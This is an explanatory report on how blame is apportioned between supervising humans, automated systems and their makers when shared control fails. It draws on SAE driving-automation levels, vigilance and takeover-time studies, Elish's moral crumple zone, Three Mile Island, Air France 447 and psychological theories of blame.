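# How blame is divided between people and automation when shared control fails

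## Shared control, the supervising human and what is meant by blame

In shared control, a person and an automated system can both steer the outcome, at once or in turn. Airline pilots and operators of power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades, and many car owners now do too. When shared control fails and someone gets hurt, others such as bystanders, investigators and jurors have to decide how much to blame the person, the machine and its makers. Much of the research on how they decide concerns the suspicion that the supervising human, whose job is to watch the automation and step in when it errs, takes more blame than their control over events warrants. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone".

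Suppose a car has driven itself along a highway at 100 km/h for half an hour. It comes to roadworks that its software cannot handle, so it sounds a chime and displays a dashboard message telling the driver to take over. Two seconds later, after traveling about 56 meters, the car hits a road worker.

The driver is the obvious person to blame, having sat behind the wheel and failed to brake, but some people will blame the car itself. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked survey participants to judge the car alongside its driver and manufacturer, partly to find out how far the public treats a car as a moral agent. The engineers who decided how early the warning should sound could also be blamed, as could the company that sold the car and told buyers what it could do, and the regulator that allowed it on the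 road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) describe control and responsibility as spread over much the same parties, from government down to the driver. The engineers may have spent months on the warning, while the driver had only two seconds to respond to it.

### Who has to watch the road

The driver's duty to the road worker depends on how automated the car was. The usual classification comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road). Most arguments about blame concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

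At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver keeps watching the road. The standard assumes that a Level 2 system will fail to recognize some events, so the driver cannot count on a warning. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must stay ready to take over, and the system must request this with "sufficient time" for a response. At Level 4 nobody in the car needs to watch or answer a request. If the system reaches its limits, it brings the car to a safe state on its own, and the person in the front seat is a passenger. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

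Blame for the roadworks crash depends on the level of automation, even though the two seconds stay the same. Under Level 2, the driver should have seen the roadworks long before the chime. Under Level 3, the driver was entitled to be reading a newspaper, so the question is whether two seconds can count as sufficient time, while under Level 4 there is no driver to blame.

The levels describe the role that the manufacturer designed for the person, so someone who neglects the road under Level 2 still has the role of driver. The manufacturer also picks the level, and that choice can shift much of the responsibility. Mercedes-Benz holds a Californian permit for a Level 3 system that may run only on certain highways, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph. From December 2026, some of its Californian customers can try a Level 2 system that lets them take their hands off the wheel at up to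 85 mph. The faster system needs no such permit because the human is still officially the driver, according to 世界新聞網's *時速85英里 12月起賓士擴大放雙手自駕 駕駛須負全責*. The company came to "regret" rushing Level 3, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Other manufacturers are moving in the opposite direction. General Motors plans to sell cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road in 2028, according to Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026).

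The public probably does not follow all this. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, looked at how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels and found a gap between the clarity the levels provide and what these groups understand. Someone who reads about a crash in the news may well not know whether the driver was supposed to be watching.

In another, simpler arrangement, the human drives and the machine is the backup. Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes briefly when a collision is imminent. SAE International does not count it as driving automation, since the driver's role never changes. In the roadworks case, the machine did the driving and the human was the backup. Formally, a Level 2 driver is still driving, but after half an hour with nothing to do, the driver is responsible for the driving more than doing it. Either kind of backup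 can fail by missing the main driver's error or by overriding a main driver who was right.

Control also does not always change hands at a clear moment. George and colleagues put 24 drivers in a simulator with two versions of a self-steering car. In one, the driver and the automation could both pull on the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way entirely once the driver pushed hard enough. During every automated drive, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, which engineers call a silent failure, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

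### Blame, causation and liability

Researchers mostly use "blame" to mean a judgment that someone deserves moral criticism for a harm. People easily confuse it with causal responsibility, the extent to which someone caused the harm, and with liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished.

Someone can help to cause an injury, or be legally liable for it, without being to blame. Suppose a van's brakes fail on a hill because of a flaw in the metal that no inspection could have found, and the van hits a pedestrian. The driver is part of the cause, having driven the van down the hill, but hardly anyone would say that the driver deserves criticism. It is hard to see what the manufacturer did wrong either. Yet in many countries the manufacturer would be liable, because the law there makes producers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless.

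Researchers do not always separate the different kinds of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues asked participants to what extent each party was "responsible for the accident", deliberately choosing a broad word to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility (the duties that come with a position, such as driver). That choice is defensible, since ordinary people mix these ideas too. But a participant who gives the driver 80 out of 100 might mean that the driver behaved badly, or only that the car's manual puts the driver in charge, and researchers cannot tell which from the score.

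### Two ways to measure blame

The format of the question also matters. With independent ratings, participants score each party separately, and the scores need not add up to a fixed total. Beckers and colleagues used separate scales from 0 to 100 for the driver, the car and the manufacturer. With fixed-total allocation, participants divide a set amount, say 100 points, among the parties. Jurors do something similar under comparative fault, a legal rule by which they assign each party a percentage of the fault.

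The same opinions can look very different in the two formats. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that people who divide 100 points keep the proportions of their independent ratings.

| Observer's opinion | Driver, rated alone | Company, rated alone | Driver's share of 100 | Company's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly critical of both | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Harshly critical of both | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
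| Critical mainly of the driver | 60 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| The same observer, on learning that the company ignored a known fault | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

The mild critic and the harsh critic give the same answers when they have to divide 100 points. The observer in the last two rows judges the driver the same way in both, yet the driver's share drops from 75 to 50. Adding a party has a similar effect. If the observer in the third row also had to consider a regulator, and thought it deserved 40, the driver's share would fall from 75 to 50 even though the observer's views of the driver and the company stayed the same.

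Neither format is the correct one. Dividing a fixed total of blame is closer to what a jury does, and it forces people to set priorities. But it cannot show whether blame for the driver rose or fell in absolute terms, and some of the claims about supervising humans are about such changes.

### Why supervising is hard

Whether a supervising human gets too much blame depends partly on what such a person can do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described most of what makes supervision difficult in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch for rare failures and rescue the system when one occurs. She thought that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and that long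 periods of it make them worse at stepping in when the system fails.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Her evidence came from Norman Mackworth. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his work. In 1943 Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

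Later experiments have mostly reproduced this curve, but researchers disagree about its cause. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, some now argue that much of the decline comes from people becoming more reluctant to report a signal, for reasons of motivation and effort, while their ability to perceive it holds up fairly well. If that is right, Bainbridge's "impossible" was too strong. It would also complicate the driver's excuse, since observers will presumably forgive a driver who could not have noticed the roadworks more readily than one who had stopped trying.

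Evidence from driving is more mixed than the radar story suggests. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall they did about as well with Level 2 automation as without it, but their performance declined more during the automated drive. In their own simulator study, Lee and colleagues told 48 drivers that the automation could not detect hazards. When driving manually, most of them acted before a potential hazard became a real one. With the automation on and their hands off the wheel, they were more inclined to wait until the hazard was real before reacting, even though they knew they could not rely on the automation to avoid it.

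Someone who has been watching, or half watching, also lacks situation awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has little information to go on. Skills also fade, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The call to take over tends to come when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. It is less clear how far this loss of skill applies to car owners, most of whom still drive by hand some of the time.

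Overtrust is another problem, because after weeks without a failure, watching starts to feel pointless. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, analyzed four sets of recordings from ordinary driving and found that people took up other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. Warnings have a limited effect. One experiment in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from IIHS, a US safety institute funded by insurers, had 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drive with it for a month. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial attention reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel just in time, and they looked away from the road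 more around the time of the reminders than they had before.

However, the AAA Foundation (2023), an American road-safety research body, found that Level 2 raised drivers' mental workload in formal test sessions, and suggested that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road than when driving by hand. But people in a test session know that researchers are measuring them, so the recordings of ordinary driving are probably better evidence of how people drive on a dull commute.

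Regulators have begun to require cars to monitor their drivers. Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has had to warn a driver who looks away for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, as Centrum.cz's *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače* explains. From July 2027, China will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to 蔺 (2026), *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*.

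Even a driver in good shape needs time to respond when the automation hands over control. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and reports an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with single-study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also calculates a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds for real cars, using figures from four manufacturers. At the longer average, the driver in the roadworks case would not yet have touched the brake when the car hit the worker. At the shorter one, the driver would have had less than a second to brake or swerve. These averages understate the problem, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest.

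The warning therefore has to come well before the driver's first movement. The studies in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds; one tested 2, 5 and 8 seconds and chose 5. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which 57 drivers had 7 seconds to get around a collision ahead at 100 km/h. Each driver faced nine takeovers, and nobody crashed. But the drivers generally wanted more time, and they did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after regaining control. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds.

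Those 57 drivers also had a fairly easy task. They had practiced beforehand, knew a request was coming, and received it within a minute of the automation switching on. The driver at the roadworks had been sitting there for half an hour.

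## Accident histories and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the term to people who operate automated systems. She argued that when such a system fails, the nearest human operator takes most of the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

She begins with how automation spreads control. Designers decide what the system does by itself and how much of it the operator can see. Managers decide on training and maintenance, and regulators decide what to allow. The operator acts within the limits they set. But responsibility does not spread in the same way, because under the rules one person must still answer for the outcome. After an accident, journalists and official investigators tend to focus on that person's mistakes. They may call these "human error", which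 in practice usually means the operator's error, not the designer's. This makes the operator look like the only faulty part of an otherwise sound system.

Elish distinguished this from ordinary scapegoating because she thought the structure of such systems produces it, without anyone having to intend it. She was writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside, though she expected the perceptions to influence the law. She also accepted that automation has made flying much safer. She first posted the paper online in 2016, two years before the fatal Uber crash in Arizona that opens the published version.

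Even if operators attract blame, they may not get more than they deserve, and the technology may not benefit from their being blamed. Both points depend on the details of her two main cases.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about 4 am, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, both as they should have. But the valve then jammed open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

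A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, according to the Kemeny Commission's 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The operators mistakenly took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were sending in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The jammed valve was at the top of this tank, and while it was open, the level in the tank could rise even as the reactor lost water. Fearing that the system was about to fill up completely, the operators cut the pumps back to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if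 the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators made a serious mistake, and Elish does not deny it. She argues that focusing narrowly on the mistake hides how others had created the conditions for it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

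In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they relied on the same misleading water level. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. But neither the company nor the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told other plants what operators should do. This is probably the best evidence for Elish's view of the accident, though she does not use it. When two crews at different plants make much the same mistake with the same equipment, the equipment and the training are likely to have contributed heavily.

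Newspapers gave a simpler account. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline describing it as "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May had a similar headline and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Elish found the same emphasis in the Kemeny report, whose early pages state that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

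That phrase is less damning of the operators than it looks. The commission's first finding attributes the accident to "human, institutional, and mechanical failures", and the commission also criticizes the manufacturer, the utility and the regulator at length. At the time, the American Institute of Physics reported that the commission had blamed "people-related problems" but had not put the whole blame on the operators. Elish acknowledges the commission's attention to systemic problems but argues that the simpler story, in which the operators were to blame, survived it. In a 1999 television documentary, a local journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. This agrees with the commission's finding about the pumps as an account of what caused the accident, but whether it also implies blame depends on what one thinks the operators could have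 known.

The company that ran the plant does not fit the argument very well either. Time's *Human error is to blame* describes a film that the company showed visitors a few months after the accident. The film attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. The company employed the operators and had bought the reactor from someone else, so it had reason to spread the blame. The headlines about human error also did little to protect the reputation of nuclear power, since public opposition to new reactors grew after the accident.

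### Air France 447

The second case is closer to the handoff from a car to its driver, because an automated system gave up control at short notice. The Airbus A330 is a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, in which the pilot's stick sends instructions to computers that move the control surfaces. Under what Airbus calls normal law, the computers block any instruction that would make the aircraft stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by pointing the nose down. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to alternate law, which gives the pilots more control and removes the stall protection.

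On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law.

One of the copilots pulled back on his stick. The aircraft climbed and stalled, and he kept pulling. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and a stall was expected at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees within about a minute and a quarter, and later 41. At that point the computers classed the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Because of the sticks' design, neither copilot could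 feel what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

Elish grants that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she defends them by pointing to their preparation. The two copilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and skills fade under those conditions, as Bainbridge had warned.

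The most original part of Elish's paper is her argument about certification. The Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes aviation safety, said the computers were "reacting as designed" when they rejected the airspeed data and disengaged the autopilot. Under the US guidance that Elish cites, an autopilot works correctly so long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang 2015) gives this time as three seconds when climbing, cruising or descending, and one second when maneuvering or approaching to land. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either number. Regulators certify the autopilot as a piece of equipment, and no certificate covers how well pilot and autopilot work together. If the failure lies in the handoff between them, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the failure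 is attributed to the pilot.

This explains how a handoff can go badly without anyone having to say that the autopilot failed. But it proves less about flight 447 than Elish suggests. The guidance she cites covers small aircraft, and airliners such as the A330 come under separate rules. More importantly, the airspeed sensors failed as well as the pilot, and the investigators put the sensor failure first in their account of the accident.

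Investigators from the BEA, the French air accident authority, described a sequence that began with the inconsistent airspeed readings and continued with "inappropriate control inputs" by the crew. Elish's evidence for a crumple zone is how the American press covered these findings. A CNN story from July 2012 opened with pilots who did not know how to react, and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognized an icing problem in these sensors and was starting to replace them.

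The legal scholar Joseph Avery goes further in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, writing that the official report also heaped blame on the pilots. That seems unfair to the investigators, because BEA's *Final Report* (2012) opens by stating that its investigations "are not intended to apportion blame or liability". But a list of causes is easy to read as a list of culprits, and many readers probably read it that way.

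In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made careless errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. On May 21, 2026, the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) reversed this and convicted both companies. It held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airline crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for such an emergency. The court rejected the defense that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), it called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and the presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them".

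Both companies are appealing, and Airbus points out that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutors' position and the investigating judges' earlier decision to drop the case. For now, though, a court that examined the evidence over eight weeks has supported Elish's view of what the pilots deserved. The ruling is also evidence against the idea that operators bear the blame permanently, but it took 17 years, and the court never had to choose between punishing the pilots and punishing the companies because the pilots had died.

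### The pilot in command

Elish's claim that the rules make one human responsible rests on a US federal regulation, which makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for", and the "final authority" on, the operation of the aircraft. The regulation shows how American law has dealt with automation in the cockpit, though it did not govern a French airliner over the Atlantic. According to Elish and Hwang, the pilot is responsible whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off, misuses it or acts wrongly on false information from it. In most cases the airline is responsible too. The main exception is when someone can prove that the manufacturer was negligent or that its product was defective.

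A rule like this makes sense because somebody must have the last word in an emergency, and people on board are safer if everyone knows who it is. But people may too readily conclude that whoever holds this role responsibility is also to blame when something goes wrong.

Elish and Hwang looked for this slide in autopilot lawsuits, which began in the 1950s. In one case, a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court blamed the pilot, partly because he had not switched on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In another, an airliner flew into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no guard. The suit against the autopilot's manufacturer failed because the equipment manual had warned about the switch.

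In other cases, courts ruled against the airline or the manufacturer. After an autopilot malfunction threw an airliner into a violent maneuver and injured a passenger, a California appeal court ruled that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. A federal appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft manufacturer Piper in a case where the jury heard evidence that an autopilot had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged.

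Elish and Hwang themselves call the early cases mixed, and few of them show a pilot taking the blame for a machine's mistake. In the turbulence case, blaming the pilot spared the air traffic controllers, and his fault was using too little automation. The claim that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers would be stronger evidence, but it comes from Elish and Hwang's correspondence with two aviation lawyers. Such wins may also be rare because crashes destroy evidence and faults in electronic parts are harder to prove than faults in mechanical ones. Elish and Hwang say a suit against a manufacturer is likely to succeed when there is physical evidence.

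The US National Transportation Safety Board named crew error as the cause of most accidents to US airlines between 1978 and 1990, a period in which cockpits became steadily more automated. This alone is weak evidence that investigators blame crews unfairly. If equipment becomes more reliable and pilots stay the same, the share of accidents that pilots cause will rise even if every investigator is fair.

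A much older crash, from 1934, is more telling. Both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. Investigators found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used. They still gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank. But the case had nothing to do with an autopilot. People may blame whoever was closest to the harm, with or without automation. If so, the moral crumple zone is an old habit that people now apply to automated systems too.

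### When the maker takes the blame

Elish gives the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. The machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, it delivered radiation while displaying an error that indicated it had not. The technician would then give the dose again. Investigators traced the fault to the software. The New York Times used the phrase "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

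She infers from the contrast that the likelihood of a crumple zone depends on timing, the operator's position, and whether the automation worked as designed. Three Mile Island and flight 447 were news at once, while the Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported them, months of inquiries had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. The Therac-25 technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and the pilots had enough information but were poorly placed to act on it. The Therac-25 also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas she considers that the automated systems in the other two cases worked as designed.

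Because the one counterexample differs from the other cases in three ways, it can't show which difference spared the technicians blame. The case can also be explained without a moral crumple zone. The technicians could not have known they were harming anyone, so people did not blame them. The plant operators and pilots had at least some chance to avert disaster, so people blamed them more. A fair-minded observer might have ranked the three groups in the same order.

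The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a useful further test because they met most of Elish's conditions, yet the manufacturer still received much of the blame. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, flight-control software pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single faulty sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle. The crashes were world news immediately, and the software had worked as designed. After the first crash, Boeing pointed to an existing checklist that the pilots could have followed. But it emerged that Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and after the second crash regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. *AI's Wide Open* (2020), a law article on the risks of adopting AI too early, mentions subsequent lawsuits against Boeing by buyers of the aircraft, pilots' unions and victims' families.

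Lawsuits are an imperfect sign of blame, since people sue whoever can pay. Still, the shift toward Boeing suggests that publicity and a system that works as designed are not enough to keep the blame on the operator. The first crew, like the Therac-25 technicians, had not been in a position to know what the machine was doing, and this probably mattered. The second crash probably mattered too, because two crashes in five months made the aircraft seem to be the problem rather than the crew. The earlier failure at Davis-Besse could have shifted blame away from the operators at Three Mile Island in the same way if the public had known about it.

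### Control, fair shares and observers

Elish chose Three Mile Island and flight 447 because they show the pattern she describes. That is legitimate when introducing a concept, and she calls hers a "provocation". The two cases establish that operators can attract heavy blame while others' failings stay in the background, but not how often this happens. To measure the frequency, a researcher would have to sample accidents without knowing in advance who got the blame, then record whom the investigators and newspapers named, both in the first weeks and some years later.

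Deciding whether the operators got too much blame requires some idea of where the blame belonged, so a bigger sample would not settle the question. Elish's standard is that blame should match control, but she gives no way to measure this, and "control" can mean different things. The pilots of flight 447 could physically have lowered the nose at any time in the first minutes, so in that sense they had a great deal of control. They had much less if control means what an ordinary crew with their training would have managed amid those alarms. Elish means the second, since she counts limited knowledge and capacity as limits on control. Someone who holds to the first can accept every fact in her account and still think the pilots got the blame they deserved.

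The histories also contain little about what uninvolved people thought. Headlines show what editors chose to print, and a reader who reached the second half of the CNN story may have finished it angrier with Airbus than with the pilots. Avery accepts Elish's account of flight 447 but objects that nobody had tested how people eligible for jury service would assign fault after a machine hands control to a human. He argues that without this evidence, lawyers and legislators cannot tell whether technology companies will get off lightly or face unfair burdens, so he ran experiments.

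## Why observers might blame the person, the machine or the company

Avery expected the people in his experiments to blame the human because research had shown that moral judgments affect which event people call the cause of a harm. Other psychologists explain blame by how easily people can imagine a better outcome, whether the thing they are judging seems to have a mind, or how much they dislike the person they are judging. Not all of these explanations imply that people will blame the driver most.

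Suppose a car with Level 2 automation reaches roadworks and follows the old lane markings instead of the temporary ones. It swerves toward a road worker. The driver should be watching but is reading a message on her phone, so she does not brake, and two seconds later the car hits the worker and breaks his leg. This is a missed intervention, in which the first driver (here the software) makes a mistake and the second fails to correct it.

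### Which error looks like the cause

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) told people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's reminders. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone, yet participants tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, had caused it.

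Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained*, use this result and later ones to explain how courts decide whether an act is connected closely enough to a harm for someone to be liable. They think people first judge whether the act was abnormal. This judgment affects how much they think the act caused the harm, which affects whether they think someone should be liable. An act can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule, and people seem to blend the two. When researchers asked people how much television it is normal to watch in a day, they gave a figure between what they thought others watched and what they thought was ideal.

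An abnormal act also makes the other causes look weaker. In one study, a wife bought the left half of a pair of bookends after her husband got the right half. Participants rated her as less of a cause of the couple owning the pair if he had stolen his half than if he had bought it. Nobody deserves blame for owning bookends, so Knobe and Shapiro infer that the effect does not come from wanting to spare someone blame. The effect disappears when either act alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. The roadworks crash would not have happened without both errors, so the effect should occur there.

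Knobe and Shapiro adopt, with reservations, a mathematical model of these judgments by Thomas Icard and colleagues. In the model, someone wondering whether an act caused an outcome sometimes imagines the act away and checks whether the outcome would still have happened. At other times they keep the act, let the other circumstances vary, and check whether it would still have been enough. The more abnormal the act, the more often people imagine it away. For an outcome that needs two acts, this gives:

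causal strength of one act = (1 − p) + p × q

Here p is the probability that the observer pictures this act happening, and q is the corresponding probability for the other act. Each is low when its act is abnormal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer finds it quite abnormal to read messages while driving (0.2) but half expects roadworks to confuse the software (0.6). The driver's lapse then scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the software's error scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the observer found both errors equally abnormal, at 0.2, each would score 0.84. The driver's score would fall even though the observer's view of her behavior had not changed.

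Avery based his prediction on Knobe and Shapiro's account. He reasoned that people generally don't think machines can act wrongly, so they will see only the human's error as wrong and treat it as the cause. This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a machine that can't be immoral can still do something abnormal, and swerving toward a person is very abnormal for a car. Observers who are used to reliable automation may find the swerve stranger than a glance at a phone. But participants singled out the professor even though professors took pens all the time, so the fact that the driver broke a clear rule may matter more than how many other drivers break it. On this account, observers should therefore tend to blame the driver, but less so as they come to expect more of the software.

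### "If only"

People also explain accidents by imagining how they could have gone differently, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) cites an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. The general idea is that people blame whoever's behavior they can most easily imagine being different.

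At the roadworks, that is probably the driver. She had the last chance to act, and if she had looked up, the worker might not have been hurt. It is harder to imagine the software's error not happening. An observer could picture the car steering correctly, but to blame the company they would have to picture engineers testing the software on temporary markings a year or two earlier, and few people know enough about the work to do that.

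This explanation predicts something different from the one about abnormal acts. Suppose the human steers toward the worker and the automatic emergency brake fails to respond. The machine now has the last chance to prevent the accident, so people should blame it more, even if the two errors are just as unusual as before. How people hear the story should also affect whom they blame. If a newspaper reports that the company had postponed an update that would have fixed the problem, readers can easily think "if only they had released it" and should blame the company more.

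In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, Spellman argues that blame may result from a repeated, two-way process involving causal reasoning and imagined alternatives. An observer who already leans toward blaming the driver may think of more things she could have done, and then blame her more. If so, the first account people hear could have a lasting effect on whom they blame.

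### Whether the machine seems to have a mind

Kneer and Stuart argue in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* that people blame a machine only to the extent that they think it capable of a guilty state of mind, such as knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. For example, nobody would say that a toaster that started a fire should have known better. In their experiment, people blamed a farm robot more when its description suggested that it understood human minds, and perhaps blamed the company using it a little less.

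The software in the roadworks case follows painted lines and seems to have no concept of a road worker, so it should get little blame. This does not settle who gets the blame instead, because the driver and the company's engineers both have minds. A low score for the car must raise someone else's only if observers divide a fixed total of points, rather than rating each party independently.

If this explanation is right, blame will also shift as cars become more sophisticated. A car that talks to its passengers and explains its decisions may seem to understand risk, so observers may give it blame that would otherwise go to its maker. For this reason, Kneer and Stuart warn against using language that attributes rich mental states to machines.

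### Duties and abilities

Malle and colleagues see blame as the result of a series of questions. An observer notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If so, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, since good reasons can justify it. If it was unintentional, the observer blames the agent only if they believe, or take for granted, that the agent had both an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Capacity covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it. Observers follow this order by default, but they can skip questions whose answers they already know.

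The driver did not mean to hurt anyone, but Level 2 automation required her to watch the road. The remaining question is whether she could have prevented the harm, which depends on what an attentive driver could have done in two seconds. The company also had an obligation, and its engineers could presumably have foreseen that the car would meet roadworks. The car itself is probably not eligible for blame. Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is eligible only if it can understand norms and adjust its behavior to them.

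They also observe that people usually need less information to judge obligation than capacity. When a car kills a pedestrian, everyone knows at once that drivers have a duty to prevent this. Capacity depends on knowledge, skill and opportunity, which take longer to establish. This may disadvantage human supervisors, because their role is obvious but the limits on their attention and reaction time are not. An observer who assumes that anyone in the driver's seat could have braked will blame the driver more than the observer's own standards justify, and should blame the driver less after learning the facts. Blame for the company should likewise rise once people learn what its engineers knew.

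There is less evidence about obligation than about capacity, since most studies describe agents who clearly had a duty. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, adapted the theory to automated cars and found that people blamed both human drivers and cars less if they had tried to prevent the crash. But they left obligation out to keep their experiment manageable. This is a serious gap for shared control, because the driver's obligation to watch separates Level 2 from the levels above it.

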